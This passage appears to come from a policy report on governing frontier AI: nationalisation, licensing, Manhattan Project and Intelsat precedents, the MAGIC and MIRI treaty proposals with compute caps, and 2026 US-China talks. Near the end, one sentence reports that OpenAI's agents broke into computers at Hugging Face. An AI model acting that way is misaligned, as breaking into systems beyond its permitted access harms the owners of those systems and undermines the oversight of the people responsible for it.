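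The disagreement also depends on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Forethought tentatively judges that centralisation would do more harm than good, but it puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. If, for example, a single project cut that risk by a fifth but raised the risk of dictatorship by three percentage points, someone who put the first risk at 30% would expect it to fall by six points and would support the merger, while someone who put it at 5% would expect it to fall by only one point and would oppose the merger. This example assumes that the two disasters are equally bad and that centralisation would reduce the risk from misaligned AI, though Forethought doubts the second assumption.

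### Rivals and researchers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would act to stop the United States from building a superintelligence that could dominate China. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project, first through spying and cyberattacks and perhaps eventually through strikes on data centres. A national project's size would make it hard to hide, and its official status would make its purpose easier to infer.

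This argument assumes that China would regard a state project as more threatening than a private one. If OpenAI were about to build a system that could disable Chinese defences, the company's private ownership would do little to reassure Beijing, which would care most about how close the system was and who could use it. Still, a public announcement that the United States was racing for a decisive advantage could provoke the confrontation years before anyone had the technology.

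Researchers might leave as well. The government can buy a company, but it cannot make its staff stay, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much power they have when they threaten to quit. A secure national project would reject people who could not get a clearance, including many foreign citizens. Others would resign because they objected to military work or could earn more elsewhere.

Schneier and Sanders accept that some staff would leave if extravagant pay ended. Civil service salaries generally stop a little below $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers can earn. But the national laboratories they admire do not have to follow that scale, because contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories and employ most of the scientists. A consortium would lose fewer people, because staff could stay with their existing employers, but the government would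 have to pay close to market rates.

### What the Manhattan Project achieved

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb programme in 1942 and tested a weapon less than three years later, at a cost of about $2 billion. This success is the main reason people use the name "Manhattan Project" for a national AI effort. However, the government was slow to begin. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. The physicist Leo Szilard believed that official short-sightedness had delayed the work by at least a year.

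In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress turned the wartime nuclear programme into a peacetime government monopoly. A five-member civilian commission, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, took over from the army. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it, though private contractors operated many of the plants. The law also restricted the spread of nuclear information, whoever had discovered it, and created a joint committee of Congress that the commission had to keep informed.

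This monopoly did keep the bomb out of private hands. No American company has ever controlled a finished nuclear weapon, and the president has the power to order the use of one. For people who regard advanced AI as a similar weapon, the monopoly is the best precedent for state control.

Secrecy and state ownership did less to keep the bomb from rivals. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. The programme had military guards, censored mail and isolated towns, so its record suggests that government security would not make theft from a national AI project impossible.

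The Manhattan Project also continued after its original purpose disappeared. Many scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the project, and Truman learned the details only after he became president.

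The secrecy also hid abuses. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the programme and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent. The public did not learn the full story until the 1990s. The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. A national AI project that judged the safety of its own models would have the same conflict.

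### Where the comparison fails

Nationalising AI would mean taking over companies that already have investors, data centres and customers, including ordinary businesses that use their products every day. The army did not have to take over an existing industry to build the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI to electricity, explosives, steel and computing, which armies need but governments mostly buy from private suppliers. It argues that nationalising an industry on that scale is expensive and that a state can keep its military advantage without doing so.

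Electricity is an imperfect comparison too, because an AI model, unlike a power station, can be stolen by copying a file and may pursue goals of its own. The most capable AI systems may be closer to weapons than to steel, while the cheaper ones that companies use to answer customers' questions are not. Aschenbrenner deals with this difference by leaving civilian uses to private companies once the most dangerous period has passed. Schneier and Sanders want the state to provide those everyday services, so the two plans would nationalise different things.

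A bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and possible to guard. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can track to some extent. But once a model's weights are published, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and the US government could not recall the models that Chinese companies have already published, even if it had a monopoly on American AI. Nationalisation would therefore give it control of the most advanced American systems, but not of AI in general.

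The Manhattan Project also had a clearer end point, because its scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded. AI developers release one improved model after another, with no agreed test for superintelligence, so an emergency project might never reach a point when its special powers should end. Congress could set an expiry date for those powers in the law and require a new vote to extend them.

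### Several licensed projects

Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954 by allowing private companies to build power reactors under licence, while the government kept control of weapons. A similar law for AI could let several companies train frontier models if they met government standards for security and testing. A central body would have to approve any training run likely to produce a much more capable system. Forethought proposes this as one way to prevent companies from cutting safety to win a race.

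Licensing would usually avoid compensation costs, because the companies would keep their property. It would also leave more than one group with the skill to notice if another tried to misuse its models. Its success would depend on the licensing body, which companies might lobby and a president might pressure. That body would have a broader task than the nuclear regulator, because AI models change faster than reactor designs.

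Forethought also suggests a partly centralised design in which one public project trains and tests the base models, then shares models close to the frontier with many private companies. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell access. The state would control the most dangerous step without deciding who can use AI. But the project's managers would still have the best model first, and the design depends on them continuing to share their work after they have become powerful enough to refuse. Congress could make refusal harder by keeping a second licensed developer in business.

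## Proposals to place AI development under an international body

If the United States nationalised or licensed its AI companies, developers in China and elsewhere could carry on as before. An international body could restrain developers in every member country and assure each government that the others were keeping to the same limits. Supporters of such a body disagree about what it should do to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

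| Design | What the body would do | What existing companies would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Check that companies and governments follow agreed rules | Their property, research and products, within the rules |
| Shared laboratory, like the physics centre CERN | Do its own research with public money | Everything, though they might lose staff to it |
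| Joint enterprise, like the satellite organisation Intelsat | Own an advanced AI system and pay companies to build it | Their property, but not control of the shared system |
| Sole developer, called the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) | Hold the only right to build the most advanced AI | Their property and their narrower products |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) identifies four jobs that need doing and proposes an institution for each. A Commission on Frontier AI would try to establish what scientists know about the risks and benefits, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation, the closest of the four to the IAEA, would set standards and might check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. An AI Safety Project, the closest to CERN,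 would give safety researchers computing power and access to models. None of these bodies would take over a company or stop others from building advanced AI.

### Inspectors and a shared laboratory

The IAEA began work in 1957. Most countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to it and let its inspectors check the declarations with measurements, cameras and seals. The agency cannot close a reactor or punish a government, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

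An AI inspectorate could visit data centres and compare a company's declarations with how its chips had been used. The inspectors would see some of the same things as the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a treaty would give them access, so the company could not end it, although the company's government could. North Korea, for example, expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.

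The nuclear treaty also exempts the weapons programmes of five countries, including the United States and China. An AI treaty with the same exemption would not cover the countries where the leading developers work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because its rules apply equally to every member, and its inspectors have visited thousands of private chemical plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but none has done so since the convention took effect in 1997. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of an AI treaty, borrows principles from both agreements.

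An AI body modeled on CERN would be less of a threat to companies. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Richer members pay more, but each member has one vote on the council. CERN does no military work and makes its results public. Openness would suit research on how to test AI models, but it would be dangerous to publish the weights of a model that could design a weapon.

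CERN spends roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, and OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter of 2026 was several times that. A laboratory with CERN's budget could not train frontier models and would have to ask companies for access to theirs, which Ho and colleagues foresee as an obstacle for their safety project. With a much larger budget, the laboratory could train its own models but would become another competitor in the race.

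### How Intelsat shared out votes

In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. It instead chose a joint enterprise, Intelsat, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Kennedy administration wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. COMSAT managed Intelsat's satellites, which the members owned jointly, and hired other companies to build them.

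The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought gives the initial US share as 60.1%, but it is 61% in the quotas attached to the 1964 agreement. The 61% figure also fits the other rules better (see the arithmetic below).

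The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own share by at least 12.5 percentage points. If L is that share, a proposal needed

votes in favour ≥ L + 12.5

When the United States held 61% of the votes, the threshold was 73.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed at least some European support. But if the members had not agreed after 60 days, certain decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, needed only 8.5 points more than the US share. The three non-European allies could then supply all the extra votes, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it.

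The formula also gave the United States a veto. The other members had 100 − L votes, so they could pass an important proposal without the United States only if

100 − L ≥ L + 12.5, so L ≤ 43.75

The US share could not fall that far under the interim rules. New members could hold no more than 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. A US share of 61% could therefore fall only to 0.83 × 61 = 50.6%, which is close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports. A starting share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%.

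In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The votes still mattered because a country that knows it will lose a vote has a reason to compromise beforehand.

The Europeans accepted American control of Intelsat in 1964 partly because the United States promised to renegotiate, and all sides expected the American technical lead to shrink. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 gave the other members more control. They capped the US share at 40%, which would have let the other members outvote the United States under the 1964 formula. A new assembly gave every country one vote, and COMSAT handed management to Intelsat by 1979. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

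### The same formula in an AI enterprise

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" founded by a small group of democracies. Each member's share of the votes would depend on its investment, and the United States would hold 52%. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

If six allies shared the other 48% equally, with 8% each, and the 12.5-point rule applied, an important proposal would need 64.5% of the votes. The United States could pass it with any two allies, so blocking it would require five of the six to refuse. The six allies together could not pass any proposal without the United States.

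The effect on safety would depend on which decisions needed a vote. If every large training run needed one, five worried allies could stop a run that the United States wanted. If training went ahead unless members voted to pause it, the United States could prevent a pause even if every ally voted for one. Allies who wanted caution would gain more from a rule that each run needs approval than from a few extra percentage points of the vote.

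OpenAI and Anthropic could compete to build the shared system, much as aerospace companies competed for Intelsat's contracts. The project's governing board would then decide when to release it. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit would still choose their companies' directors, but those directors could influence the shared system only by turning down the work.

AI companies would lose more from this than AT&T did. Governments had paid for much of the early satellite research, and the US government had a monopoly on the rockets, but private companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic would also fight the plan or demand compensation, whereas Congress created COMSAT for the purpose.

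America's allies would have more bargaining power than they did when Intelsat was founded in 1964. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so the United States could not easily go ahead without them. Forethought expects this to make a joint AI project more useful to the United States but slower to negotiate. It argues that Intelsat deserves consideration alongside CERN and the Manhattan Project, but does not claim that such a project is desirable.

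The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on China. The Soviet Union's rival to Intelsat began only in 1971 and stayed small, whereas Chinese companies already train capable models. Excluding them from an international project might lead them to develop AI faster.

### One permitted developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member countries would ban everyone else from doing so. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as a program that reads medical scans. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop developing advanced AI, and their best researchers might move to the consortium.

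A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would house the consortium in closed-off buildings with an isolated computer network and security-cleared staff. It would also cap the computing power that anyone else in the world may use for training. Without the cap, the consortium would have to rush to stay ahead of companies that broke the ban, and would lose the time for safety research that justifies its monopoly.

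Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to such a ban and what laws would enforce it. The MAGIC proposal therefore describes a goal, and its critics mostly doubt that the goal is achievable.

### The treaty drafted in 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, believes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" (*Summary*, 2026). Its governance team therefore wants nobody, including an international laboratory, to build it for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

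The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, and has inspectors monitor runs above 10²². Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling existing models that members considered safe, but could not train successors at a similar scale.

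To enforce the limit, governments would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. The owner of a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip of 2023, would have to keep it in a registered and monitored facility. That sounds excessively strict for equipment that a small company could afford, but the arithmetic explains it. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would take

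10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the limit. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would reach it in three days. Inspectors can therefore mostly ignore a handful of chips, but need to know what every large data centre is doing.

Better training methods would undermine a limit on computing power. If developers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today, more than GPT-4's training is estimated to have used. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on training one model across many scattered computers.

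The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to defend. Inspectors can count chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity, but researchers can develop a good idea with little equipment. To enforce the ban, governments would have to question researchers, protect informers and decide which papers people may publish. Even then, a state could hide a small team more easily than a data centre. Defenders of the ban can reply that a hidden team would still need many chips to exploit its ideas, so the two bans support each other. That seems right for the next few years, but less so the longer the treaty lasts.

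In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues say the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, it proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to processing plants, and would license and inspect the rest. The authority would have resembled MAGIC more than today's IAEA.

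The United States offered to stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of international control was working. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. This demand was aimed at the Soviet Union, which had a veto in the Security Council.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out controls. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have had the Americans destroy those bombs with no way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

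The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Some historians doubt that any offer would have worked, since Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945. Others put more of the blame on American terms and conduct. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder.

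The Baruch Plan's failure counts heavily against any proposal that asks China to accept inspections, or a permanent second place, before the United States gives anything up. A cap on training would be easier to balance than the Baruch Plan, because it would stop both countries at the same time and neither yet has superintelligence. Both governments might also fear losing control of an advanced AI system, whereas nobody in 1946 thought a bomb might act on its own.

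The failure of the Baruch Plan is weaker evidence against inspection without international ownership, because governments later agreed to such inspection. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text linked to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's leaders, lists in its notes the agreement on the IAEA's statute in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991. By then the two superpowers had built tens of thousands of warheads. An AI agreement might come too late if both sides had already built the systems it was meant to prevent.

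### Who would enforce the rules?

No court can make the United States or China obey a treaty the way a court can order Anthropic to obey a US law. Both countries can veto Security Council resolutions against them, and both have nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft treaty lets members respond to a violation with penalties such as trade restrictions, and with sabotage or force as a last resort. These measures might work against a small country, but attacking a Chinese or American data centre could start the kind of war the treaty was supposed to prevent.

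Supporters can reply that the superpowers kept to arms control treaties without a world police force, because each side could detect cheating in time to respond and preferred the treaty to a race. An AI treaty would need the same conditions. Those conditions would not hold if one side believed that a few months of secret training could give it a permanent advantage, because the other side would have no time to respond.

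### Delay and the privileges of founders

START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, while Intelsat took two years from the US law to the interim agreements. The US government moved quickly by negotiating with a few allies and leaving the hardest disputes for later. It kept the talks out of the UN partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them. An AI body founded the same way might start in time, but without China as a member it could not stop the main foreign competitor.

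An international body could also be slow once it existed, if dozens of governments had to approve each experiment. Forethought's proposal would give other countries a say in only a few decisions and leave daily business to the United States. That would make the project faster and more acceptable in Washington, but the allies would need to identify correctly, in advance, which decisions they should have a say in.

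Countries that join late have reason to distrust the founders. Under Intelsat's interim rules, newcomers together could hold at most 17% of the votes. The United States gave up its majority in 1973, after its bargaining position had weakened, but a country that leads in AI might use AI to extend its lead. Forethought recognises that in that case the United States would be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control. A promise to renegotiate would be more credible if the project's special powers expired automatically on a fixed date unless members agreed on new voting shares.

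MAGIC raises the most extreme form of the worry about concentrated power. As a world monopoly, it would have no competitors, while a government with a national AI monopoly would still face foreign ones. If MAGIC's systems could defeat any army, no one could match the power of whoever controlled them.

Its supporters can answer that many governments would have to agree before anyone used the systems that way, but the country hosting the computers could send soldiers to seize them. Forethought therefore wants members to share control of the chips and model weights. For instance, engineers could encrypt the weights and split the key between several countries, so that no one country could run the model alone. That would protect the members from each other, but it would not protect countries outside the project if the members acted together.

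### What the United States and China have agreed

No government has given an international body any power over frontier developers. The United Nations came closest to the advisory commission that Ho and colleagues describe when its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel can assess evidence but cannot inspect or restrict anyone.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reports that the two sides held the first session in September as part of trade talks in the United States.

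During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the United States and China formally established the dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither statement limits training, allows inspections or places any duty on a company.

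Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced a different agreement between the presidents, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

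The new understanding is fragile. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a "major" military operation, and whether an officer's five-second approval of a computer's recommendation counts as human control.

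The incident channel could be more useful, but it isn't clear that it works yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

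Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and the United States wants to prevent that. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November, days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

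The dialogue could still help prepare for an inspection treaty. If officials learn to agree on what an incident is and how to test for dangerous abilities, they will have some of the definitions such a treaty needs. But allowing foreign inspectors into an American data centre would be a much bigger step than setting up a telephone line.

### Whether developers would submit

Leaders of AI companies have supported international bodies in principle. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. They suggested that companies could voluntarily start following some of the rules such an agency might set. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a combination of a CERN and an IAEA for AGI. The last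 step in Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI is cooperation among governments.

No frontier developer is known to have made a binding offer to obey an international body. Endorsing an agency that does not exist places no constraints on a company, and a company that hopes for global rules can use their absence as a reason to continue developing AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further by promising to stop competing under certain conditions, but it leaves OpenAI to judge when the promise applies.

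A company could commit itself more firmly before any treaty exists. Anthropic or OpenAI could promise in its charter to admit inspectors from any body that both the United States and China recognise, and to accept that body's limits on training. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's nonprofit could then replace directors who ignored the promise. The company would risk little if there were never a treaty, and its managers would find it harder to lobby for an exemption if there were one.
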